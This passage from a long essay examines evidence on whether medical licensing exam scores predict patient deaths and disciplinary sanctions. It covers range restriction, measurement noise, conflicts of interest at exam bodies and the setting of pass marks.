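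In the reanalysis, 2.7% of patients died. A 6% reduction would lower that to about 2.5%, or 1.6 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. In the same model, each additional year of age raised a patient's odds of death by 5%, so having a doctor who scored one SD higher was associated with about the same change in risk as being a year younger.

### How much depends on the physician

Abulela and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in patients' risk of death lay between physicians and how much between hospitals. Their model gives each physician and each hospital its own baseline log odds of death. Before they added any other information, the variance of these baselines was 0.19 between physicians and 0.48 between hospitals. In a logistic model, everything else that separates one patient from another, including chance, has a fixed variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. The physicians' share is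 therefore:

0.19 / (0.19 + 0.48 + 3.29) ≈ 5%

The same calculation gives 12% for hospitals. The remaining 83% lies between patients of the same physician in the same hospital.

These shares limit what any test of a physician can predict. A physician's score is the same for every patient they treat, so it cannot explain why one of those patients dies and another survives. Even a test that captured everything about a physician that affects survival could account for only the 5%.

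The choice of physician could still matter a great deal to a patient within that limit. The square root of 0.19 is 0.44, so a physician one SD worse than average at keeping patients alive raises the odds of death by a factor of *e*^0.44, or 1.55. If an average physician's patients have a 2.7% risk of dying, the risk would be about 4.1% with a physician one SD worse and 1.7% with one who is one SD better. But even a perfect test of physicians would predict which patients die with an AUC of only about 0.62.

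USMLE scores fall well short of this limit. A one-SD difference in scores corresponds to a difference of 0.06 in the log odds of a patient's death, about a seventh of the 0.44 for a perfect test. This gives an AUC of about 0.52 for patient deaths. The estimated variance between physicians was 0.19 both before and after Abulela and colleagues added the scores to their model, so almost all the differences in patient death rates between physicians came from something the scores did not measure.

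The percentages don't fully separate the effects of physicians and hospitals. If the best physicians gather at the best hospitals, the hospitals' share may include some of the physicians' effect. The physicians' 5% may also include differences unrelated to skill, such as whether a physician regularly takes the sickest patients. The figures apply to deaths in the hospital from five common conditions. A surgeon's skill might account for a larger share of deaths after a difficult operation.

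### Objections to the Pennsylvania results

Bryan Carmody, the doctor who writes The Sheriff of Sodium, published nine criticisms of the 2024 Pennsylvania study. Some concern the researchers, who came from the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME). NBME helps run the USMLE and controls access to the scores, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. Carmody also points out that results can depend on how researchers analyze the data. In an experiment he cites, 29 teams used the same data on red cards in soccer to test whether referees penalized darker-skinned players more, and their odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. The 2025 reanalysis partly answers this concern, because a different statistical model gave nearly the same result, but it too came from researchers at NBME.

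Carmody also objects to how the team chose its patients and doctors. The team left out patients who moved between hospitals, which could distort comparisons because small hospitals often send their sickest patients to larger ones. It also left out doctors who described themselves as hospitalists (specialists in treating hospital inpatients), an odd choice for a study of hospital deaths.

Carmody also objects that the effect is small. The NBME team had compared it to the benefit of low-dose aspirin for people who have already had a heart attack or stroke. Carmody counters that mortality differed by only 0.2 percentage points across the middle two-thirds of doctors. For each standard deviation increase in a doctor's score, patients also left the hospital less than two hours sooner. The two views of mortality are compatible, because a treatment that saves two people in a thousand does little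 for any one patient but can be well worth giving to a million people. An exam resembles such a treatment only if the knowledge it tests causes the difference in mortality.

Carmody's most serious objections concern that question. One is that the study assigned each death to one physician, even though emergency physicians, radiologists, specialists and whoever is on call at night may all affect whether a hospital patient survives. This probably makes the association look weaker than it is, because differences between high and low scorers are harder to see when outcomes partly reflect the work of colleagues with unrelated scores. But if high scorers tend to have better colleagues, it would make the association look stronger than it is.

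That is likely, because of what Carmody calls the Matthew effect, in which an early advantage leads to further advantages. American hospitals use USMLE scores to choose their residents, so a student with a slightly higher score may get into a better training program and then get a job at a better hospital. The score then predicts patient survival partly because hospitals used it to select doctors, and an exam on any subject might also predict survival if hospitals relied on it. Carmody suggests that the prestige of a doctor's medical school, or even the average income where the doctor was born, might predict deaths about as well.

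Other results from the models add to this doubt. In the 2024 study, patients of female doctors had 18% lower odds of dying than those of male doctors, a gap as large as that associated with about 3.5 SDs of exam scores. In the reanalysis, patients of doctors trained abroad had 17% lower odds than those of American graduates, equal to about three SDs. These groups may provide better care, but they may also work in different places or treat different patients in ways the hospital records do not show. The same could be true of high scorers.

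### Comparing doctors in the same hospital

Comparing doctors who work in the same hospital reduces the effect of career sorting. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, did this for 6,898 hospitalists who had finished their training between 2016 and 2018. They used the hospitalists' scores on ABIM's certification exam, which internists take soon after residency, and 455,120 hospital stays by Medicare patients (median age 79) from 2017 to 2019. The statistical model had a separate baseline for each hospital (a fixed effect), so differences in staffing, equipment or reputation between hospitals could not produce the association between scores and patient outcomes.

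Patients of hospitalists in the top quarter of exam scores were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients of those in the bottom quarter. Since 3.5% of all patients died within seven days, this is a difference of about 0.28 percentage points, or 2.8 deaths per 1,000 stays. The table converts the other results the same way.

| Outcome | Overall rate | Relative change, top against bottom quarter (95% interval) | Approximate difference per 1,000 stays |
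|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days | 3.5% | −8.0% (−13.0% to −3.1%) | 2.8 fewer |
| Death within 30 days | 8.8% | −3.5% (−6.7% to −0.4%) | 3.1 fewer |
| Readmission within 7 days | 5.6% | −9.3% (−13.0% to −5.7%) | 5.2 fewer |
| Readmission within 30 days | 16.6% | No significant difference | |

The absolute difference in deaths was about the same at 30 days as at seven. The relative reduction was less than half as large at 30 days because many more patients had died by then. If better care caused the difference, it kept some patients alive for at least a month.

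High scorers also called in specialists 2.4% more often. Tamblyn and colleagues had found that Quebec family doctors with higher scores also had higher consultation rates. Knowledge may protect patients partly by helping doctors recognize when to ask for help.

The difference is far too small to see in one doctor's record. The hospitalists had an average of 66 stays each in the data, so about two of each doctor's patients died within seven days. The gap between the top and bottom quarters was 2.8 deaths per 1,000 stays, or one death in about 360 stays. Across the whole study, though, about 320 fewer patients would have died within seven days if the bottom quarter of doctors had matched the top quarter's death rate, assuming they treated a quarter of the patients.

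Comparing doctors within the same hospital addresses Carmody's objection about better workplaces fairly well. It also addresses much of the problem of transfers, since these doctors work under the same transfer policies, and it includes the hospitalists whom the Pennsylvania study left out. But it does not remove every effect of career sorting. A doctor who trained at an excellent residency program takes that training to their next job, and the training may have raised both the exam score and the quality of care. The score would then still be a useful predictor, but making other doctors study harder for the exam would not necessarily save lives.

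High and low scorers may also treat different kinds of patients. Their patients should be similar if a hospital gives each new patient to whoever is on shift. But some hospitals may steer difficult cases to the doctors they trust most, which would hide part of the benefit of having a high scorer. Gray and colleagues adjusted for patients' recorded characteristics, but records do not fully show how sick someone is. Comparing doctors within a hospital also does not show which team member was responsible for a death.

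Gray and colleagues' 8.0% difference between the top and bottom quarters corresponds to about 3% per SD, since the average scores of those quarters are about 2.5 SDs apart on a bell curve. This is roughly half the size of the Pennsylvania result, so perhaps half of the Pennsylvania association came from higher-scoring doctors working in better hospitals. The Pennsylvania reanalysis did allow for differences between hospitals, but its method assumes that they are unrelated to doctors' scores, which Carmody disputes. But the two studies used different exams, patients and definitions of death, and the confidence interval for Gray and colleagues' result runs from about 1% to 5% per SD, so other explanations are possible.

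In December 2024 *JAMA*, which had published the study, ran letters about it from other doctors and a reply from Gray and Landon, two of the original researchers. The exchange appeared under the title *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Brateanu, Auron and colleagues, 2024).

### Care that came before the test

ABIM has since found a similar association for its newer Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment, which doctors can take instead of an exam every ten years. They answer up to 30 questions every three months, may look things up, and get a pass or fail decision after five years. ABIM (2025) described a study of more than 4,000 hospitalists who took part in 2022 and 2023, covering over 260,000 hospital stays by Medicare patients. Patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter were 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients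 of those in the bottom quarter, a difference of 4.1 deaths per 1,000 stays. Readmissions within seven days were 5% lower, or 3.1 fewer per 1,000.

The relative difference in deaths matches the one Gray and colleagues found for new doctors. The absolute difference is larger because the death rate was higher, at about 5%. The rate may have been higher partly because the data include the early years of the pandemic.

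However, these patients were in the hospital during the two years before their doctors began the assessment. The study therefore shows that scores and outcomes are correlated, but it did not test whether scores predict later deaths. Because the care came first, taking part in the assessment cannot have improved it. The doctors' knowledge had probably changed little since they treated these patients, so scores might predict future deaths about as well as they correlate with past ones. But experience could also have affected the scores. For example, a doctor who worked on a well-run ward may have learned more there while their patients did better.

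### Exams and supervisors' ratings

Gray and colleagues also tested whether supervisors' ratings of doctors during residency predicted the same outcomes. Supervisors watch residents treat real patients for years and rate them on "milestones" that cover knowledge, patient care, professionalism and other skills. Neither the overall ratings nor the ratings of medical knowledge alone predicted any of the outcomes. Patients of doctors with high overall ratings were 2.7% more likely to die within seven days than patients of those with low ratings, with a confidence interval from 5.2% less likely to 10.6% more likely.

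The interval is consistent with a small benefit but excludes one as large as the 8.0% associated with exam scores. Exam scores may have been the better predictor because every candidate faces the same standard. A supervisor compares residents with others in the same program, so a rating of "high" may mean different things in a strong program and a weak one. Supervisors may also hesitate to give low marks to people they work with every day. Gray and colleagues' results do not show which explanation is right.

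Supervisors' ratings may contain useful information that these results miss, because deaths and readmissions among elderly inpatients are a poor test of whether a doctor explains things clearly or treats colleagues well. The Canadian complaint study found that examiners' marks for communication predicted complaints, while marks for history-taking and problem solving did not, so observation can predict some outcomes. In Medical Xpress' *New analysis links resident physicians' exam scores to patient survival* (2024), Landon says that the ratings may still be valuable to the people who run training programs. They can use a rating to decide what a resident should practice next, even if it does not predict which doctors' patients will die.

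## What studies of those who passed can and cannot show

Because the American studies cover only doctors who passed the licensing exam, nobody knows how often those who never passed would have harmed patients. Likewise, an AI model that a company never releases has no record of real-world use. Statisticians have formulas that correct for missing outcomes and for badly measured ones. Missing outcomes probably make little difference to the American results, because few candidates fail permanently. Unreliable disciplinary records are a bigger problem and harder to correct for.

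### Range restriction

A correlation depends partly on how widely people's scores differ. McManus, Dewberry and colleagues (2013), in *Construct-level predictive validity of educational attainment and intellectual aptitude tests*, imagine a medical school whose students all have three As in their A-levels, the British school-leaving exams. Grades there could not correlate with later performance, but an applicant with three Es would not have done as well. In 1943 the psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge a selection exam by how well it ranks the people it selected.

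This effect, which statisticians call range restriction, is milder when an exam excludes only the lowest scorers. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, simulated 1,000 applicants to a medical school that admits the top 20% by the sum of entrance test scores and school grades. The test's correlation with later success was 0.57 among all applicants but 0.37 among those admitted.

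A small part of that drop came from selecting applicants on both test results and grades. Applicants with weak test results got in only if they had strong grades, which also helped them succeed, so the test looked less useful than it was. Adjusting for grades raised the correlation to 0.40. Range restriction accounted for the rest of the drop. Something similar could happen in medicine if hospitals hire doctors with low exam scores only when they have other strengths.

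When the test alone decides who gets in, the standard correction is:

r_c = r·u / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among those admitted, r_c is the estimated correlation for all candidates, and u is the SD of all candidates' scores divided by the SD for those admitted. If r is 0.20 and u is 1.5, the top of the fraction is 0.30 and the bottom is √1.05, or about 1.02, so r_c is about 0.29.

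The formula assumes that a straight line links scores to outcomes, above and below the pass mark, and that outcomes scatter equally widely around the line at every score. If scores and outcomes both have an SD of 1 among those admitted, the line has a slope of r. The score then accounts for r² of the variance in outcomes, and the other 1 − r² is scatter. Among all candidates, scores have an SD of u, so the variance that the score accounts for grows to r²u², while the scatter stays the same. The total variance is therefore 1 + r²(u² − 1), and its square root is the formula's denominator.

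The size of the correction depends on how many people the exam keeps out. The table shows the corrected value of an observed correlation of 0.20, assuming that scores follow a bell curve and everyone below the pass mark is permanently excluded.

| Share of candidates admitted | u | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.06 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 1.19 | 0.24 |
| 63% | 1.50 | 0.29 |
| 20% | 2.14 | 0.40 |

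A u of 1.5 therefore describes an exam that permanently excludes more than a third of its candidates. The American licensing exam is much less selective. At least nine in ten candidates pass Step 2 CK on the first attempt, and many of the rest pass later. Abulela and colleagues warn that their Pennsylvania results probably understate the link between scores and deaths because the lowest scorers never got a license. They are right in principle, but the understatement is probably small because so few candidates are excluded.

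Most of the medical studies also report odds ratios, which range restriction affects less than correlations. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) notes that selecting people directly on a test lowers its correlation with an outcome but does not bias the regression slope. The change in risk for each additional point should therefore be about the same with or without the failed candidates, if the relationship is linear across the full range of scores. An odds ratio per SD changes only because the SD is larger when failed candidates are included. If 2% of candidates never passed, an odds ratio of 0.75 per SD among licensed doctors would become about 0.74 per SD among all candidates.

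It is hard to check whether the line continues below the pass mark. Zimmermann and colleagues cite a study of learner drivers in which people who failed the theory test took the practical test anyway. The researchers hid the practical test results of those who had failed the theory test, and a statistical method still recovered the true correlation well. A medical board could not do this without letting failed candidates treat patients.

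Studies of the British certification exams come closest to showing how people who fail an exam would perform, because doctors who fail these exams can go on practicing. Wakeford and colleagues found a linear relationship between scores and sanctions, even among the lowest scorers. But all of these doctors had already qualified, so the result may not apply to people who could not pass a licensing exam.

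### Range restriction in the British exams

In the MRCP(UK) exam for hospital physicians, candidates who fail Part 1 usually do not take Part 2 or PACES. A study that includes only doctors with all three scores therefore leaves out many of the weakest candidates, and this selection can hide an association.

Wakeford and colleagues analyzed the data both for all 44,314 doctors and for only the 20,299 who had taken all three parts. To include all the doctors, they used multiple imputation, which fills in each missing score with plausible values based on the available information and repeats this many times (here 100) to reflect the uncertainty. In that analysis, each additional standard deviation on Part 1 was associated with an odds ratio for sanctions of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.94), after adjustment for the other two parts. Among the doctors who had taken all three parts,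 the odds ratio was 1.01 (0.82 to 1.24), so Part 1 did not appear to predict sanctions.

The researchers attribute the difference to range restriction and to the overlap in the knowledge that Parts 1 and 2 test. Part 1 had an AUC of 0.67 among everyone who took it but only 0.59 among those who also took PACES. These figures do not adjust for the other parts, which suggests that selection matters even without that overlap. But the confidence intervals for the two odds ratios overlap, so chance may explain some of the gap. The imputation also assumes that the known scores and other data are enough to predict how the missing candidates would have done.

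For the MRCGP, the general practitioners' exam, imputation made little difference. The odds ratio for the knowledge test was 0.74 with imputed scores and 0.77 without, and for the clinical exam it was 0.57 with them and 0.58 without. Missing scores restrict the range only when they depend on ability. Most of the doctors without a clinical score had not taken that exam yet, and they were about as able as the others.

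In these British data only the scores were missing, and the researchers knew whether each doctor had been sanctioned. In a licensing study the outcomes are missing, so researchers must rely more on the assumption that the pattern continues below the pass mark.

### Noise in the test and the outcome

Correlations also fall when the test or the outcome is an unreliable measure. If the errors are random, the observed correlation is:

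r_observed = r_true·√(reliability of test × reliability of criterion)

Unreliable measurement weakens an observed correlation, which statisticians call attenuation. The observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the true correlation is 0.30 and the reliabilities are 0.90 for the test and 0.50 for the outcome, the multiplier is 0.67 and researchers would observe a correlation of about 0.20.

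Research on hiring has measured how noisy some outcomes are. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, report an average reliability of 0.61 when two supervisors rate the same worker's performance, and 0.46 when the worker is a manager. Objective counts over a longer period are more reliable. The number of items that supermarket cashiers scanned per minute had a reliability of 0.80 over one week and 0.95 over four weeks.

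Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate the true correlation, but they have to decide which noise to remove. Sackett and colleagues correct for errors in the outcome but not in the test, because an employer, like a licensing board, has to make decisions with the test as it is. McManus and colleagues correct for both, as well as for range restriction and for the limit on grades, since many applicants already had the highest possible. Their corrections raise the average correlation across six studies of British medical students from 0.17 to 0.45. The higher figure estimates how closely the underlying abilities are related, so it overstates how well real grades and tests could predict performance.

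Patient deaths are a noisy measure of a doctor's skill, even when hospitals record every death correctly. Abulela and colleagues had about 87 patients per doctor, of whom two or three died, so luck strongly affected each doctor's death rate. Their estimate of the variation between doctors implies a reliability of about 0.3 for one doctor's rate. Their model also implies a correlation of about 0.14 between exam scores and a doctor's underlying effect on survival. Multiplying by √0.3 gives about 0.08, roughly the correlation that a simple comparison of scores with death rates would show. Noise therefore reduces the correlation by almost half, but the correlation would be weak even without it.

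### How reliable are disciplinary records?

Measuring the reliability of discipline would require two boards to judge the same cases independently. Without such a test, the best evidence comes from comparing states. *Variations by state in physician disciplinary actions by US medical licensure boards* (Harris and Byhoff, 2017) found large differences between them. AuntMinnie's *States vary in punishment for wayward physicians* gives the study's rates as 7.93 actions per 1,000 doctors in Delaware and 2.13 in Massachusetts. Byhoff told the site that a violation punished with a fine in one state could lead to the loss of a license in another. The Hospitalist reports that states with more major actions did not necessarily have more minor ones, so the differences are not simply due to some boards being stricter about everything.

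The advocacy group Public Citizen blames the boards for all of this variation, arguing in *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023* that there is no reason to think doctors in one state behave worse than those in another. That is an assumption, and Harris allows that misconduct itself may vary, along with how often people report it and how often boards investigate. Nortley and colleagues argued in *The BMJ* that British sanctions for sexual misconduct by doctors are also inconsistent, according to BMJ Group's *Sanctions are inconsistent and overly reliant on subjective evidence, say experts*.

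Missed cases are a smaller problem for these studies than discipline unrelated to what the exam measures. Suppose that 2% of low-scoring doctors and 1% of average doctors deserve discipline. If boards catch half of the offenders in each group, the rates fall to 1% and 0.5%, and the odds ratio is still about 2. The estimate is less precise because there are fewer cases, but it is not biased. If boards also discipline 0.5% of each group for reasons unrelated to their scores, the rates become 1.5% and 1%, and the odds ratio falls to about 1.5.

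Errors can also make an association look too strong, as would happen if low scorers tended to work in stricter states or if employers watched them more closely. The study of Step 3 scores adjusted for the board responsible, so differences between states are unlikely to explain its result, but closer scrutiny by employers could. The attenuation formula assumes random errors, so using it in such cases would further inflate a correlation that was already too high. Correcting for noise or range restriction also enlarges any part of a correlation that comes from high scorers getting better jobs.

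### The dispute over correction

Psychologists who study hiring have argued for years about how to correct for range restriction, and their choice changes how useful their tests appear. An influential 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter put the correlation between general ability tests and job performance at 0.51. In 2022 Sackett and three colleagues lowered this estimate to 0.31. They also lowered the figures for work samples, in which candidates do part of the job, from 0.54 to 0.33, and for structured interviews from 0.51 to 0.42. Structured interviews moved to the top of the list of predictors, and ability tests were no longer among the best.

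Sackett and colleagues accept the correction formulas but object to how researchers used them. When an employer hires people with the test being studied, it can compare the spread of scores among applicants with the spread among those it hired, and the difference may be large. But in about 80% of the studies, the people tested already had the job and had got it some other way. Researchers applied the correction from the first kind of study to both kinds. Hiring by another method substantially narrows the spread of test scores only if that method and the test have a correlation of about 0.70 or more, and different methods rarely correlate above 0.50.

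Oh and colleagues reply that this does not justify omitting the correction for every study of current employees. They cite evidence that range restriction is substantial for ability tests (a u of around 1.4) and much smaller for personality tests (around 1.1). Employers rarely have applicants' scores for studies of current staff, but that does not mean there was no restriction. Oh and colleagues would estimate the missing spread from national data on applicants, reduced by about 10% because applicants for one job are more alike than applicants for all jobs.

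Both sides have looked for evidence in the uncorrected results. If hiring with the test restricts the range of scores more than hiring without it, correlations should be lower among people hired with it. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, cite a 1980 analysis that found correlations of 0.23 in studies that tested people first and measured performance later, and 0.21 in studies of current employees. Sackett, Berry and colleagues, in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, answer that this analysis combined studies where employers had used the test to hire with studies where they had not. A 1984 review that separated them found correlations of 0.34 for current employees, 0.30 for applicants whose employers ignored the test and 0.26 for those hired with it. This supports Sackett's side, although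 the jobs and tests may also have differed.

The old estimate for ability tests depended heavily on a 1983 analysis by Hunter, who had no data on applicants. He pooled employees from many jobs and used the spread of their scores instead, which implied a u of about 1.5. When Sackett and colleagues applied the method to newer data on about 38,000 people, with the 10% reduction, they got 1.06. Correcting an observed correlation of 0.20 would give 0.29 with Hunter's figure and 0.21 with theirs.

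Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the 2022 ranking "flawed and misleading". They argue that tests may appear to differ in value only because their scores were restricted by different amounts. Their criticism is reasonable, since leaving out a correction also assumes something about the missing applicants. But a large correction based on the wrong group can add more error than leaving out a small one.

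The hardest part of this dispute does not arise with licensing exams. The exam itself decides who enters the profession, and the exam body has the scores of everyone who took it, including those who failed, so it can calculate u directly. Sackett and colleagues support making the correction in such cases.

### Studies by the bodies that run the exams

Much of the American evidence comes from organizations with a stake in the result. Both Pennsylvania studies of patient deaths came from NBME, and ABIM's researchers led the comparison of doctors within the same hospital. The surgery and emergency medicine boards have also studied their own certificates.

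The findings may still be right. Exam bodies hold the scores and have good reason to check whether their exams work. They have also published unfavorable results, such as the finding that Step 1 and Step 3's simulated cases predict discipline only weakly.

A stake in the result can affect which studies get published, how researchers analyze the data and what they conclude. Abulela and colleagues describe their work as part of NBME's continuing research on validity, and they declared no conflicts of interest. They conclude that their result supports using the exam for licensing decisions. That conclusion goes too far, because an association among licensed doctors cannot show that having the exam saves lives.

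Their result is also barely statistically significant. The association between scores and deaths was similar in all six models they fitted, which is reassuring, but all six used the same rules for choosing records. The researchers kept the stay in which a patient died, or one stay chosen at random if the patient survived. Another rule might have given a slightly different result, and outsiders cannot check this.

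The best protection against this kind of bias is for teams that do not run the exam to find similar results. Tiffin's team, based at British universities, got a result for the practical part of PLAB that closely matches NBME's for Step 2 CK. Wakeford and colleagues worked mainly at Cambridge and University College London and took their sanctions data from the public register, but one of them, McManus, had earlier co-written papers on MRCP(UK)'s scoring and on changes to PACES, so they were not complete outsiders. Tamblyn, at McGill University, led the Canadian studies of prescribing and complaints, although the complaints study had co-authors from the Medical Council of Canada, which runs the licensing exam.

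The link between scores and discipline therefore has reasonable support from outside the exam bodies. The link between scores and patient deaths has less outside support, because the main hospital studies came from two of those bodies, NBME and ABIM. An outside team with access to the same records could test whether those results depend on which patients, hospitals and statistical model the researchers chose.

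## Where to set the pass mark

Exam bodies set the pass mark by asking experts what a barely competent candidate could do. Data on later sanctions show no score at which the risk suddenly drops. A stricter pass mark would refuse at least 15 doctors who would not later be sanctioned for every one who would. Whether that is worth doing depends on how much harm comes from wrongly refusing a doctor and from wrongly licensing one.

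### Expert judgment

Many written medical exams use the Angoff method, in which judges estimate how likely a minimally competent candidate is to answer each question correctly. Judges who find this difficult can imagine 100 such candidates and estimate how many would get the question right, according to *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method*. If three judges thought that 90, 80 and 70 of the 100 would choose the self-injectable epinephrine in the question about the boy with the bee sting, their average would add 0.8 to the pass mark. The pass mark is the sum of these averages over all the questions.

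The pass mark for the written part of PLAB, the British exam for doctors who trained abroad, is set this way. The GMC's *External Examiner Report* (2024) describes a panel of doctors who had recently worked with trainees in their second year after graduation, the level that candidates must match. The panel members entered their estimates privately, discussed the questions where their estimates differed widely, and could then revise them. They also had some statistics on earlier candidates' answers.

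Clinical exams often use the borderline-group method, which bases the pass mark on real performances. Examiners mark each candidate on a checklist and separately give an overall verdict, such as fail, borderline or pass. The pass mark is the average checklist score of the candidates they judged borderline. Because that group may be small, a variant called borderline regression fits a line to all candidates' verdicts and checklist scores. The pass mark is then the score the line gives for a borderline verdict, as *How to set the bar in competency-based medical education* explains. The practical part of PLAB now uses this variant, according to the GMC's *Understanding your results*.

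Both parts of PLAB then add one standard error of measurement, the typical error in a candidate's score, to the pass mark. A working group that reviewed the exam for the GMC in 2014 defended this margin for the practical part, arguing that a candidate who passes by luck could endanger patients.

Neither method uses data on what doctors do after they pass. The judges may well know what a safe doctor needs to know, but nobody has to check their estimates against later sanctions or patient deaths.

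Different methods can also give very different pass marks for the same test. Tappan, Freeland and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards*, applied four methods to a 48-item checklist for physical therapy students helping a patient to move in bed. The Angoff method gave a pass mark of 67.8% and the borderline-group method gave 86.1%. Of 92 students from an earlier year, 91 would have passed at the lower mark and 56 at the higher one.

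Tappan and colleagues preferred a method that set a higher standard for the 14 items that judges considered critical to patient safety. This choice is sensible because examiners' pass and fail verdicts depended mainly on those items. But it still relies on examiners' opinions of what makes a student safe.

The way an exam's error margin is calculated can affect how many candidates pass. Pulse's *MRCGP assessment pass mark too low, academics tell GMC* reported in November 2025 that Richard Wakeford and other exam specialists had complained about the British general practitioners' clinical exam. Examiners give three marks in each of 12 acted consultations, and RCGP, which runs the exam, treats these as 36 independent scores. The complainants say there are only 12 independent scores, so RCGP's method makes the exam look more precise than it is, which shrinks the error margin and lowers the pass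 mark by two or three marks. Wakeford estimates that more than 150 extra candidates pass each year as a result. RCGP replied that its method is robust and evidence-based.

In Wakeford's research on an earlier version of the clinical exam, the fitted risk of a sanction was about 2% for a doctor one SD below the mean and 4% for a doctor two SDs below. If the 150 resemble those doctors, three to six of them would receive a sanction over a similar period, which gives a rough idea of the risk to patients.

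### No natural boundary

A minimum standard makes most sense under what Wakeford and colleagues call the "good-enough" model, in which risk falls as scores rise to some point and then levels off. A board could put the pass mark at that point and ignore differences above it. The popular idea that a few "bad apples" cause most of the trouble is a version of this model. Under the "more-is-better" model, extra ability makes little difference at low levels but matters more and more as ability rises.

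The British data fit neither curve, because the log odds of a sanction fell in a straight line as exam marks rose. Allowing the line to bend did not significantly improve the fit for any of the five exams. Wakeford and colleagues think this is because a doctor does many tasks, each with its own threshold for how much knowledge is useful. In mathematics, for example, a market trader needs arithmetic but gains nothing from calculus, while a researcher on elliptic functions needs far more than school mathematics. Adding a doctor's many tasks together could produce something close to a straight line. Wakeford and colleagues conclude that pass marks exist for administrative convenience.

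The evidence for a perfectly straight line is limited, because each exam had only 238 to 424 sanctioned doctors, perhaps too few to reveal a slight curve. Even if the line is straight in log odds, the risk itself falls faster at low scores than at high ones. On the general practitioners' knowledge test, the fitted risk falls by 1.8 sanctions per 100 doctors from two SDs below the mean to one SD below, but by only 0.3 per 100 from one SD above the mean to two SDs above. A board therefore has good reason to concentrate on the lowest scorers, but the data do not show which score should be the pass mark.

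A graph can easily suggest a boundary that does not exist. *Assessment of the value of polygenic risk scores* (Hingorani, 2025) examined genetic scores that combine the small effects of many DNA variants to predict disease. When researchers plot the risk of heart disease against a person's percentile, risk seems to rise sharply in the top 5%, as if these people were a separate group. The same data form a straight line when risk is plotted on a logarithmic scale and scores are measured in standard deviations.

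### How many doctors a pass mark would catch

Suppose 1.3% of candidates would later be sanctioned, close to the rates in the British and American studies. Suppose also that these candidates score 0.68 SD lower on average than the others, the gap that Wakeford and colleagues found, and that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. A board sets a pass mark that rejects 5% of the candidates who would not be sanctioned.

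1. On a bell curve, 5% of people score more than 1.645 SDs below the mean. The pass mark is therefore 1.645 SDs below the others' mean.
2. The sanctioned group's mean is 0.68 SD lower, so the pass mark is only 1.645 − 0.68 = 0.965 SDs below it.
3. On a bell curve, 16.7% of people score more than 0.965 SDs below the mean. The pass mark therefore catches about 17% of the sanctioned group.
4. Among 100,000 candidates, 1,300 would receive a sanction, and the pass mark catches about 217 of them. It also rejects 5% of the other 98,700, or 4,935.
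5. Dividing 4,935 by 217 gives about 23 wrongly refused candidates for each one caught.

The other 1,083 doctors who go on to receive a sanction would pass, and most of them are not unusually weak candidates. In this example, 58% of the sanctioned group score within one SD of the unsanctioned doctors' average. Hingorani describes the same pattern in disease, where most cases arise among the many people at near-average risk.

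By Hingorani's standards, a screening test is poor if it catches 15% of cases while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else, and good if it catches 80% at the same false-positive rate. A good test needs a gap of about 2.5 standard deviations between the two groups' average scores. Even with such a test, the board would wrongly refuse nearly five candidates for each one it correctly refused, because sanctions are rare.

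The gap of 0.68 SD is also on the high side, which makes the exams look more predictive. Wakeford and colleagues found an average gap of 0.49 SD within groups of the same sex, place of training and, for British graduates, ethnicity. With that gap, the pass mark would catch 12% of the sanctioned group, with 31 wrong refusals for each one caught. The weaker American association, an odds ratio of 0.75 per SD, implies a gap of about 0.29 SD. The pass mark would then catch 9%, with 43 wrong refusals for each one caught.

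Moving the pass mark changes both numbers. The table returns to the 0.68 SD gap.

| Others rejected | Sanctioned group caught | Caught per 100,000 candidates | Wrongly refused | Wrongly refused for each one caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 65 | 987 | 15 |
| 5% | 17% | 217 | 4,935 | 23 |
| 10% | 27% | 356 | 9,870 | 28 |
| 20% | 44% | 567 | 19,740 | 35 |
| 50% | 75% | 977 | 49,350 | 50 |

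With a lenient pass mark, only the riskiest candidates fail, so there are fewer wrong refusals for each correct one than with a strict mark. But nearly all the doctors who later receive a sanction still pass. Refusing candidates at random would produce 76 wrong refusals for each candidate who would later have been sanctioned.

The base rate matters even more. The next table keeps the pass mark that rejects 5% of the others and changes only how common sanctions are. The 0.5% and 3.1% rates are for British doctors in their first and fifth decades after graduation.

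| Base rate | Caught per 100,000 candidates | Wrongly refused | Wrongly refused for each one caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 17 | 4,995 | 299 |
| 0.5% | 84 | 4,975 | 59 |
| 1.3% | 217 | 4,935 | 23 |
| 3.1% | 519 | 4,845 | 9 |
| 10% | 1,673 | 4,500 | 3 |

*Performance of polygenic risk scores in screening, prediction, and risk stratification* (Hingorani, Gratton and colleagues, 2023) found the same effect with real data. A typical genetic score for heart disease produced about eight false alarms for each true case among people aged 50, 5% of whom develop the disease within ten years. Among people aged 40, whose risk is about 2%, the same score produced more than 20 false alarms for each true case.

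### Limiting the number of attempts

Candidates whose ability is below the pass mark can also pass if they retake the exam enough times. Someone with a 20% chance of passing on each attempt has a 59% chance of passing at least once in four attempts and an 89% chance in ten, assuming the attempts are independent and the candidate learns nothing in between.

This was one reason the GMC's working group recommended a limit of four attempts at each part of PLAB. The group found little evidence for any particular limit in comparable exams, but moderately strong evidence that candidates stop improving after about four attempts.

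Tiffin and colleagues estimated the effect of such limits using the records of 21,329 doctors who had passed PLAB and whom they could follow for at least five years. In that time 176 received a sanction or warning. A limit of four attempts at both parts would have excluded only two of those 176, along with 278 doctors who received neither.

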